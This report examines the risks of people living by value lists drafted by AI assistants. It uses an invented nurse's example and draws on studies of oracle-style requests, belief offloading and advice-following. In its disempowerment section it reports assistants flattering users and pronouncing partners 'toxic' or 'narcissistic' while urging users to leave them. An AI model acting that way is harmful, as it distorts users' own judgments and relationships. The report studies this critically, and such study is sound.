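# Risks of Adopting AI-Written Values as One's Own Rules

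## What it means to adopt values written by an AI

AI assistants are chatbots and agents built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them for work and factual questions, but also ask them for help working out what they care about, what to aim for and how to live. Some ask an assistant to write the answer as a list of values or principles, and some of those people then try to follow it. The worry is that they will rely on the list for decisions they used to make with their own judgment.

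This report uses an invented example throughout. A hospital nurse has talked to an assistant for months about shifts, sleep, a difficult ward manager and other things. One evening she asks it to turn those chats into ten rules to live by. The assistant writes the list in under a minute, and she likes it. One rule reads "no work requests after six." Some weeks later, a colleague in crisis calls her at seven in the evening. The call is in a sense about work, but the colleague is also asking for help.

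### Values, preferences, goals and rules

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge actions. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) adds that people rank their values by importance, and that values differ from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action or object, because values hold across situations. The nurse's care for her colleagues and her wish for rest are both values in this sense, since both matter to her at six, at seven and on holiday.

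A preference is narrower than a value. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates what a person considers important (a value) from what she thinks is true (a belief) and what she chooses over something else (a preference). The nurse may prefer early shifts to late ones without thinking that anything important depends on it. A goal is a result that she can reach and be finished with, such as a specialist qualification by next spring. Schwartz calls values "desirable goals", but he means broad aims that nobody completes.

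An operating rule is a standing written instruction that a person applies to later choices without reopening the question each time. Suppose a hospital worker adopts the rule "No work requests after six." The rule presumably serves some value, but its wording doesn't make clear which one. It may be meant to protect her rest, in which case a ten-minute call would do little harm. Or it may be meant to stop the hospital from treating her evenings as free staffing, in which case it was never meant to exclude a colleague in trouble.

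Single-word values are loose in the same way. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow a close conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes. On this account, "honesty" covers several values. One person who prizes honesty attends to how strong the evidence is, another to whether a listener might misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true when spoken.

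Schwartz also observes that people rarely notice their values in everyday decisions, except when an action would serve one value and damage another. The seven o'clock phone call presents the nurse with such a conflict. She would probably feel the pull of both values if she had no rule, but a rule lets her treat the matter as settled before she feels either.

### Advice, editing, drafting, and living by the draft

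People confuse four different things when they talk about getting values from an AI. The nurse could ask the assistant whether to pick up the phone tonight, which is asking for advice that applies only to that evening. She could write her own sentence about wanting her evenings back and ask the assistant to tighten it, which is editing. She could ask the assistant to decide what her values are and put them into words, which is drafting. "AI-written values" here means the result of drafting, a statement whose wording and selection of values come mainly from an assistant. Finally, she could live by the draft, which happens outside her conversations with the assistant.

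*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction similar to the one between editing and drafting. It sorts personal requests to language models by how much judgment the user hands over, and defines oracle use as asking the model for an interpretation, judgment, decision or script instead of material for forming one's own. A model acting as an "editor" revises text that already contains the substance of what the user wants to communicate, while a "ghost-writer" determines what to say. For advice, the paper distinguishes a "decision-maker" that selects one course from a "strategist" that lays out several. The nurse's request for ten rules is a request for ghost-writing, though unusually the nurse is also the intended reader.

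This scheme doesn't cover whether users live by the draft, because Cheng and colleagues classify requests, and we can't tell from a request what the user did next. The nurse might have put her ten rules in a drawer. The worry applies only if the assistant drafts the rules and she then runs her life by them.

Some ways of drafting values with an AI leave far more of the work to the person. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an assistant should consider when it answers contentious questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants mostly began with goals, norms, rules or slogans. The model then asked about meaningful choices they had made and what they had paid attention to, until it could write a short "values card" in its own words, based on those actual decisions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented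 by the process. The nurse had no such interview before getting the rules.

### Where the ten rules come from

Three things shape the nurse's list. The first is her prompt, which determines more than she may notice. She asked for ten rules, so she got ten, regardless of how many her chats supported. She also left much unspecified, such as which parts of her life the rules should cover. Cheng and colleagues note that assistants rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill the gaps and commit to an answer.

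ChatGPT's memory can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. When the feature launched in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly stored what users told it to remember. Since 2025 a background process has also combined material from many conversations without being asked, and OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a more capable version. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system holds, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave details out and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. So the nurse can trace her six o'clock rule only part of the way back to things she typed. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market this feature, Gaertner (2026) argues that such a record consists less of what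 the user said than of what a system inferred the user meant.

The rest comes from training. After a model has learned from a lot of text, developers adjust how it answers. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two common methods. In one, paid raters compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers tune the assistant to score well with that second model. In the other, developers write a short "constitution" of principles, and a language model uses it to produce the comparisons. With either method, it is hard to tell afterwards which rating or principle led to a particular answer. Where the nurse's chats give little detail, these general tendencies can shape more of her rules.

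Yun and colleagues tested how well an AI could do something close to what the nurse asked for. Twenty people, all in their twenties, chatted with an AI companion over several weeks about whatever came up. An AI then used only those chats to answer a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf, and the participants compared the result with their own answers. On average, 63.6% of the AI's ratings fell within one point of the person's own on a six-point scale. That is better than chance, but by less than it sounds, because two people answering at random would land that close about 44% of the time. When participants saw both value charts without labels, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own survey and five chose the AI's.

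For the nurse, the errors matter more than the averages. The AI sometimes assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. A tired nurse typing to an assistant after a bad shift might complain about the calls and have no reason to mention the colleagues she would get out of bed for. The AI could then wrongly conclude that she cares little about them.

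### When a draft becomes a conviction

A person can read a rule, and even like it, without yet holding it as their own. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the most precise account of how a person gets from one to the other. Cognitive offloading is using something external to do mental work, such as a phone to store passwords. Belief offloading is the special case in which a person uses something external to form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading.

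The first condition is uptake, which means that the person commits to a proposition because of how the system's output framed it or what the output recommended. The nurse meets this condition if she had only grumbled before the assistant's draft turned her grumbling into a policy. She doesn't meet it if she had been telling friends for a year that she stops at six, because the assistant only restated a view she already held. She can meet it even if she feels that the decision was entirely hers.

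The nurse then acts on the belief by reasoning from the rule or behaving as if it were right. For example, she tells the ward manager that she does not take calls in the evening, or she does not answer when the phone rings at seven.

The belief is integrated when it keeps guiding her across different settings, long after the chat. Months later, she turns down a Saturday request on the same grounds. She perhaps also begins to think less of colleagues who pick up, a spread to neighbouring beliefs that Guingrich and colleagues call a cascade.

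Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions, but later allow that uptake and action may be enough, with integration marking the point where the offloading becomes stable. The looser reading fits the nurse better, because at seven o'clock on the night of the call she has taken up the rule and is about to act on it, but it isn't yet clear whether it will stay with her. Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish this offloading from delegation, where a person has the system do the research but makes the judgment herself.

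A value does not fit these stages as neatly as a factual belief does, because their conditions concern a proposition, and "no work requests after six" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. The nearest proposition is something like "my free evenings matter more to me than being reachable." That can be true or false of her, but she cannot test it as she would test a belief about visiting hours, which she could discover was wrong by finding the door locked. The closest thing to a test is reflective endorsement, meaning that she still accepts the value after informed thought about where it came from and what it implies.

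Unlike a belief about visiting hours, a value can become true of her because she adopted it. Even if the draft was wrong about her in March, after a year of guarding her evenings she may care about them more than she did, and the draft would then describe her well. Yun and colleagues point to this danger when they warn that an AI's profile can lead a person to treat a passing state, such as a student's exam stress, as a permanent trait.

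Guingrich and colleagues leave open whether anyone can offload a moral commitment. The idea may make no sense, because a commitment that rests on someone else's say-so was never the person's own. If so, the nurse follows her rule without holding the value behind it. That would change the explanation of what went wrong, but the colleague's call would still go unanswered.

### What older sources of values did differently

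Hardly anyone works out their values alone, so dependence on an outside source cannot be the only objection to adopting values written by an AI. A religion gives its members rules that nobody chose for them individually, but it also gives them clergy, fellow members and a long record of argument about exceptions. A parent who teaches a child values knows the child and has to live with the result. A self-help book may sound as confident as any chatbot, but its author has never met the reader, so she has to work out for herself how the advice applies to her.

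Coaches usually work by asking questions, and software can do that too. *GROW* (2026) describes an AI coach that takes users through four areas of life, including work and relationships. In each area, it asks what matters to them and has them rate from 1 to 7 how closely their actions match it, before turning to goals. The user supplies the values here, so the involvement of an AI does not by itself make the nurse's case distinctive.

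AI assistants differ from the old oracles in how available they are and how closely their answers fit the user. Cheng and colleagues recall that people once travelled great distances to consult the oracle at Delphi. The nurse can consult an assistant at five past seven with the phone still ringing. The old oracles gave ambiguous answers regardless of who was asking, and the ambiguity was useful, just as people who flip a coin often learn what they wanted from how they feel about the result. An assistant gives a specific answer shaped to the user. It may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter her, in which case the ten rules repeat her own leanings while seeming to confirm them independently.

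Fluency adds to this. When the man whose concern for national security the AI had underrated read its explanation that he didn't really think about the issue, he began to agree: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues count this as automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's own. This is one remark from a small study, but a fluent explanation was enough to make him doubt the opposite answer he had given in writing.

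The last difference is that a few suppliers serve many people. Most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so a change to one model could push many people's beliefs in the same direction, according to Guingrich and colleagues. They add that the size and direction of any such effect are unknown. Such reach is not new by itself, since a large church or a best-selling book also reaches millions, but believers know that they share a scripture. The nurse's list looks like hers alone, even though the tendencies that filled its gaps are common to everyone who uses the same model. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the AI overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. If an assistant leaned that way across millions of private lists, no single user could see it.

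### The argument for the worry

The case against living by such a list has six premises, which do not form a single chain of reasoning. The whole case depends on the first. The problem described in the second does harm only in combination with the fourth, because a gap in a rule is harmless if the person notices it. The problem described in the third could harm even someone who applies her rules with great care, since she would be following the wrong thing.

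1. People ask assistants to draft values or rules for them, and some go on to live by the drafts.
2. Written rules omit much of what tacit judgment tracks, tacit judgment being the ability to see what a situation calls for without being able to state fully how one knows.
3. The assistant's selection and wording alter the value, so that the person ends up following something other than what she cared about.
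4. People apply the adopted rules without checking them against the case in front of them.
5. Judgment that people no longer exercise weakens, which leaves them less able to notice when a rule misfires.
6. Through deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of its source and not because one sees the reasons for it, responsibility for the resulting acts moves away from the person who performs them.

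When people adopt AI-written values as operating rules, they weaken the unwritten judgment they need in particular cases and become less answerable for what they do.

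## How often people ask AI to settle questions of value, and act on the answers

The large studies of 2025 and 2026 offer only indirect evidence for the first premise, that some people live by values an assistant drafted. They measured how often people ask an assistant to judge or decide a personal matter, and how often they do what it suggests. Both are common among people who bring personal questions to an assistant. How strongly this supports the premise depends on how closely asking about a single decision resembles asking for general rules to live by.

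### How common personal questions are

Most messages to AI assistants have little to do with values. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. Another 28.8% sought practical guidance, which may include some questions about how to live.

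Surveys produce much larger figures because they count people instead of messages. In a representative sample of 2,189 British adults, nearly one in five said they turn to AI for personal advice (Ipsos, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*). Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) found that 43% of UK adults have asked a chatbot about something personal, but Uswitch is a price-comparison company, and the personal matters in its survey were mostly health, money and careers. These figures are compatible with the message counts because the nurse could send hundreds of messages about rotas and sleep for every one about what she stands for, and a pollster would still count her among the people who ask.

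### Eight ways of asking

Counting conversation topics doesn't show whether the person or the AI is making the judgments. Someone can discuss her marriage with an assistant for an hour and make every judgment herself, or she can ask in one line whether to leave. The typology from Cheng and colleagues separates these cases by pairing an oracle role with a non-oracle role for each of four tasks. The questions below are invented examples of what the nurse might ask about her colleague's call.

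| Task | The assistant supplies the answer | The assistant supplies material |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I dread her calls?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons for dreading calls?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I selfish if I don't pick up?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see it if I don't pick up?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I pick up?" | Strategist: "What are my options when she calls?" |
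| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her a text saying I can't talk." | Editor: "Make this text to her kinder." |

Of the examples Cheng and colleagues give, the closest to the nurse's request is someone asking what their fitness goals should be. They classify that example as "decision-maker", so the nurse is asking for a decision as well as ghost-writing.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted each message into one of the eight roles or into none. Two human experts agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. The sorting was cautious because a message that only described a situation didn't count as a request. If the nurse typed that she was exhausted and the phone kept ringing, the model would assign no role, even if she was hoping for a verdict.

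Cheng and colleagues applied these eight roles to two public collections of chats. WildChat, which runs from February 2023 to May 2024, had 60,376 prompts left after an initial filter removed purely factual and creative requests. ThoughtTrace dates from 2026 and has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. The roles covered 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace ones. In both collections, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong asked for the answer outright. About 45% of the questions about what to do asked the assistant to choose.

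Some of that 90% probably reflects how people talk. People ask "Am I being unreasonable?" even when they expect a long conversation with a friend rather than a ruling. The model sorted messages by their wording, so it may have counted some users as wanting a verdict when they would have been happy with something to think about. The difference matters less with an assistant than with a friend, because an assistant that rarely asks what the user meant will tend to give a verdict either way.

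Among WildChat's personal questions, the shares of interpreter and evaluator requests rose over time, while the share of strategist requests fell. As a share of all messages, only interpreter requests showed a statistically significant rise. In ThoughtTrace, oracle use was more common among people under 34, men, and those who used AI at least weekly.

### What people think they are asking for

Public chat collections over-represent heavy users and people who don't mind strangers reading their conversations. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked people to donate their private histories through a tool that labelled the messages and passed on only the labels. They looked for people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, donating 140,834 messages from December 2022 to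 August 2026.

The share of oracle requests rose over those years, with a correlation of 0.80 between the share and time. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose, with 1 being a perfectly steady rise, and not by how much, so a rise of a few points could score as high as a doubling. Requests to decide and to interpret increased, while requests for options fell. Cheng and colleagues can't fully separate changes in users from changes in the assistants, which went from early ChatGPT to much more capable systems over the same years.

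Most of these people misjudged how they used AI. They ranked the roles in which they used it before seeing any analysis, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Decision-maker came fourth in their rankings but first in their messages. Deliberator, the role in which the assistant lays out considerations without ruling on them, came second in their rankings but second to last in their messages. People also tended to underestimate their use of oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the other roles.

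So the nurse could sincerely but wrongly report that she uses the assistant to think things through. If people don't notice how often they ask an AI to decide things, a questionnaire testing the first premise would probably underestimate how many let an AI tell them what they value.

After seeing the analysis, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One said they knew they used AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" In agreeing, they were again accepting an AI's account, but the tool also showed them examples from their own messages that they could check it against. 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Only six leaned toward having an assistant tell them what to do. The rest wanted help reaching their own conclusions or an equal balance of the two.

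One participant described asking AI to make decisions during stressful periods and going back to working things out alone once life returned to normal. That seems tolerable for single decisions. It works less well for rules, because a rule written during a stressful period stays in force afterward unless the person remembers to reconsider it.

### An assistant compared with a supposed stranger

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people are more likely to ask for a verdict when they believe they are talking to an AI rather than a person. Each of 520 Americans picked a real decision they were unsure about, in their relationships or at work, and discussed it over six to eight turns. In one condition, participants knew they were talking to an AI, which was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, they believed they had been matched with another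 participant, but their partner was one of the same three models, instructed to play a human participant, with delays added to make this convincing.

Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to a partner identified as an AI and 11.1% of messages to one presented as human. Most of the gap came from people asking the AI to decide for them. In the AI condition, 65.4% of participants sent at least one oracle request, compared with 51.2% in the other condition.

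A model played the human, so the experiment does not compare an AI with a person. The conditions differed in label and probably also in style, since a model playing a human participant may write more tentatively than one that isn't playing a role, and so get fewer requests for a ruling. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. A stranger from a research site is also a poor stand-in for the person someone would ask instead of an assistant. The nurse would more likely ask her sister, who knows her and might say the question is silly.

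Of the people who thought they were talking to a human stranger, 51.2% asked that person within a few minutes to settle something personal for them. Handing over a judgment is ordinary behaviour that an AI assistant seems to make more common.

The 20% figure is not an estimate of everyday use, because the experiment told people to discuss a decision they were torn about. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 95,405 messages from an existing three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots. Oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that affirmed its users, 5.5% to one that contradicted them, and 4.4% to one that did neither. The share grew over the three weeks for the affirming chatbot.

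### When users hand over moral judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed both users' messages and the assistant's replies in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and from the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgments don't reflect his own values, or his actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts his beliefs. He might see the forest accurately but be pressured, without noticing, into ranking economic needs above protecting it, although that isn't what he cares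 about most. Or he might have accurate beliefs and judge by his own values, but have the assistant write a public comment that fails to express them.

This definition concerns outcomes, not abilities. The person who sent the wrong comment was disempowered even though they could still have written the right one. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she owns a GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Deference counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of the three distortions. If the nurse's ten rules describe her accurately and she acts on them, she is not disempowered under this definition, regardless of how she got them.

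Researchers can seldom tell from a chat log what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for each distortion. They rated value judgments on four levels. At "none", the assistant helps the user clarify her own values. At "mild", she sometimes asks for its opinion on values but makes the final judgment herself. At "moderate", she regularly relies on it to decide what is right and wrong. At "severe", she systematically hands moral judgment over to it, for example by announcing that she trusts no other ethical guidance.

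Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's research summary *Disempowerment patterns*. Severe potential for distorted value judgment appeared in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, or about 700 in the whole sample, compared with 1 in 6,000 for distorted action and 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. Mild cases of each type were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

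These averages are low partly because so many people use Claude to write software. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any type of distortion. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. The 8% covers all three types of distortion together, so it is too high as an estimate of how often people hand over value judgments.

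The number is also approximate. A language model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every mild case as moderate would meet it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Their description of these conversations is more useful for the premise than the rates. They grouped 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgment and summarised the groups. In nearly all of them, the user asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or whether something counted as manipulation. The assistant most often responded by judging someone's character. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, some lasting 200 exchanges, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and users decided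 to end relationships based on its judgments. Users rarely pushed back. The conversations mostly didn't escalate, and users kept returning for more verdicts.

So these users delegated moral judgment, but mainly about other people's character and their own past actions. Asking for a verdict on a boyfriend could harm him more than asking what one's principles should be, but it affects the user's other decisions less directly.

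### Regretted messages and unnoticed changes of value

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The distorted actions included messages to partners, former partners and relatives that users had let the assistant write. Some users later complained that the words weren't theirs, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers found no actual distortion of a user's value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations.

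That result is weaker than it looks, because the method could detect harm only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user who sends her ex-boyfriend the wrong message can often do this, because the message clashes with values she still holds and his reply arrives within the hour. But if her values have shifted, she has lost the standard she would have used to notice the harm. If the draft has displaced the nurse's concern for her colleagues, she won't regret the unanswered call. She will think she kept to her principles, and may even thank the assistant.

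Even if some of the old concern survives, she would probably feel the regret on the ward some weeks later, and she would have no reason to mention it in the chat that produced the rules. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not have connected a complaint in June with a list from March. They make a similar point when they compare the process to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

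Even with longer records, a lack of regret would not show whether a person changed her values for good reasons, after an honest argument with an assistant, or for bad ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she valued beforehand and whether she endorses the change on reflection.

The finding of no cases also applies only to that sample. The method used by Sharma and colleagues must have flagged some conversations with signs of actually distorted value judgment in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, because they report below-average approval for such conversations there. In the same set, moderate or severe potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the most personal topics. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed over the year. Sharma and colleagues do not identify the cause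 of the increase.

### Whether people do what the assistant suggests

Asking an AI for a verdict is harmless if the person then ignores the answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of whether people act on such advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial had 2,302 participants, chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed its advice.

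Of those who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had acted on its suggestions. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked with it about hobbies and also received suggestions. Either advice about hobbies is very easy to take or people like to say yes to researchers, and probably both are true. Nobody checked what participants had actually done. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a safer measure than the 75.6% figure of what a conversation about a personal problem adds.

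Some participants may also have counted things they were going to do anyway. Someone who already planned to go to bed earlier can truthfully say she followed advice to do so, even though the advice changed nothing. But participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which is hard to explain if the assistant was only repeating their plans back to them.

High stakes did little to deter people from following advice. More than 60% followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity but still a majority. Few of the problems were grave, so these rates may not hold for decisions as serious as whether to leave the country.

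GPT-4o had access to personal details about half of those discussing a problem, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but GPT-4o had little personal information compared with the months of chats behind the nurse's list. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a long memory could have a larger effect, but their trial did not test this.

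The advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and after two to three weeks there was no difference. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Well-being is also an incomplete test of a value. The nurse might sleep better for keeping her six o'clock rule, but her well-being score wouldn't include her colleague's bad night.

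山下 (2026), in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, a Japanese news report, describes a larger version of the trial, which had 6,474 UK adults and added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-4o. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, and again there was no lasting gain in well-being. The pattern is therefore not limited to one model. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

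### One request, many decisions

None of these studies followed anyone who lives by a standing set of AI-written rules, and their methods would barely detect what the nurse does. Cheng and colleagues counted requests, Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations, and Luettgau and colleagues asked about advice from one 20-minute chat.

Counting requests understates the nurse's case. She asks once, then applies the answer to every evening call for a year. In the typology, that is a single oracle message. On the severity scale for value judgment it might rate as mild, because the higher levels require repeated requests for rulings, which a rule makes unnecessary. Someone who asked an assistant every night whether to answer the phone would look far more dependent than the nurse, although she would at least be considering each call.

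The advice trial has the opposite problem. A participant could say yes after doing one thing once, within three weeks, while the conversation was still fresh. Living by a rule means remembering it months later and applying it even when it is inconvenient. Probably far fewer than three quarters of the people who receive such a list do that.

The closest example to the nurse's request is one person's informal test, *AI for life strategy advice*. The writer asked eight AI tools to suggest improvements to an existing set of life plans and scored the results from −5 to +5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1, ChatGPT got 0, and Auren, a commercial product for life guidance, got −2. Unlike someone who takes a list on trust, this writer already had plans and judged the suggestions critically.

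The premise is only that some people live by rules an assistant drafts. According to Cheng and colleagues, more than a billion people use conversational AI each month. If one user in a hundred thousand asked for rules and kept to them, ten thousand people would be in the nurse's position. The real share could be a hundred times larger or smaller, and neither the chat logs nor the advice trial can narrow that range.

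## What written rules leave out of practical judgment

Even if people live by rules an assistant wrote, that does harm only if the rules lack something they need. The second premise is that the rules lack much of what a person uses to tell what a situation calls for. Philosophers supported this view with two separate claims long before chatbots existed. One is that applying any rule takes a skill that isn't itself a rule. The other is that no set of rules, however long, gives the right answer every time.

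### Knowing how to use a rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing truths about it. In his example, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it. If he does, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to carry it out.

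A person who has learned a set of maxims also needs to know when each one applies. If he learns this as another maxim, he needs to know when to apply that one too. Ryle borrows an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a further premise, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as well and still doesn't see it. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the conclusion. At some point a person has to apply a rule well without consulting another rule.

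Some philosophers try to stop this regress by saying that a situation can trigger a person's knowledge of a rule without any further act of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies that the stored rule then doesn't explain how the person acted intelligently, which it was supposed to do. On either view, acting intelligently takes more than the words of the rule.

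The nurse's rule is "no work requests after six", and when her colleague calls in distress, she has to judge for herself whether the call is a work request. So she can't rely on her list of rules alone, even if she wants to. But the list may lead her to ask only whether the call counts as work, when she might otherwise have asked what her colleague needs.

Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge "tacit", and began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described how people acquire such knowledge in five stages, from novice to expert. Learner drivers change gear at the speed their instructor gave them, while experienced drivers respond to the hill, the load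 and the sound of the engine, usually without thinking of any rule. On this account, experts who go back to following the rules perform more like beginners.

None of these writers thought rules were useless. Ryle compared them to banisters for toddlers, and he allowed that a generally conscientious person who is puzzled about what to do may rely on maxims for a while to fill a gap in her know-how. The nurse may well have such a gap. If she has said yes to her ward manager for ten years, she is a beginner at refusing, and a crude rule may suit her. The trouble is that the same five words also apply to comforting frightened people, which she does for a living and already knows how to do.

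Ryle also distinguished knowing how to behave from knowing how to give advice. Giving good advice takes the ability to abstract, to express and to impress, and someone can have all three without knowing how to behave. A well-phrased rule is therefore weak evidence that its writer, whether an AI assistant, a priest or a newspaper columnist, would have known what to do about the phone.

### Why a longer list would not be enough

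Ryle's regress would arise even for a complete rulebook, but Aristotle doubted that anyone could write one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he held that generalisations about conduct are true only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception. He called the ability to judge well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and thought it came with experience, which is why a young person could be good at geometry without being wise.

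In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that nobody can be reliably kind without also being fair. A kind person is sensitive to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact about a situation is that someone has a right to something, and the kind person must see this even though insisting on the right will upset somebody else. McDowell thinks the same is true of the other virtues, and concludes that they are all a single ability to see what a situation requires. If he is right, a list with one rule for kindness and another for fairness leaves out the most important part, which is knowing when each should give way.

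McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains this only in part, since she presumably also had reasons to go to the party. She acted on that concern because her friend's trouble stood out to her as the important fact that evening. McDowell denies that anyone could rank concerns in advance for every predicament, though a fixed ranking would explain her choice more simply. The nurse's list is a small attempt at such a ranking, because it treats the hour as more important than who is calling or why.

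McDowell argues that these judgments can be consistent even if no formula lies behind them, and he uses an example from Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he had already written ruled this out. People expect each other to write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, the lack of a formula for kindness doesn't show that kind people are merely following their moods.

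Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Acting well in a situation depends on seeing which of its facts matter most.
2. Which facts matter most changes from one situation to the next, in ways nobody can list completely beforehand.
3. A written rule picks out certain facts beforehand and directs the person to act on those.
4. So any written set of rules will sometimes give the wrong answer.
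5. Noticing when this has happened takes the ability described in step 1, and a further rule about exceptions would have the same fault.

Philosophers disagree mostly about step 2. But the worry about AI-written values depends only on the much weaker claim that ten short rules don't list everything that could matter, which hardly anyone would deny.

### Rules that cover too much and too little

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose, which he calls its background justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to a case that its purpose gives no reason to cover, as when a restaurant's "no dogs" rule keeps out a well-behaved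 guide dog. It is under-inclusive when it fails to apply to a case that its purpose does cover, as when the same rule doesn't exclude bears.

If the nurse's rule is meant to stop the hospital from treating her evenings as free staffing, it is over-inclusive when it shuts out a colleague in crisis. It is under-inclusive when her manager asks her at twenty to six to redo next month's rota by morning. The request comes before six, so the rule allows it, and she works until eleven.

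If the rule's purpose is instead rest, the rule serves it by keeping her from answering a long, upsetting call that would make her lose sleep. Ignoring her colleague might still be wrong given everything she cares about. Schauer distinguishes this kind of wrong result from one that defeats the rule's own purpose, and the nurse can tell which she faces only if she knows what the rule is for. She would probably remember if she had made the rule herself after a bad winter. A list written by an assistant may come with no reasons, or with reasons she never had.

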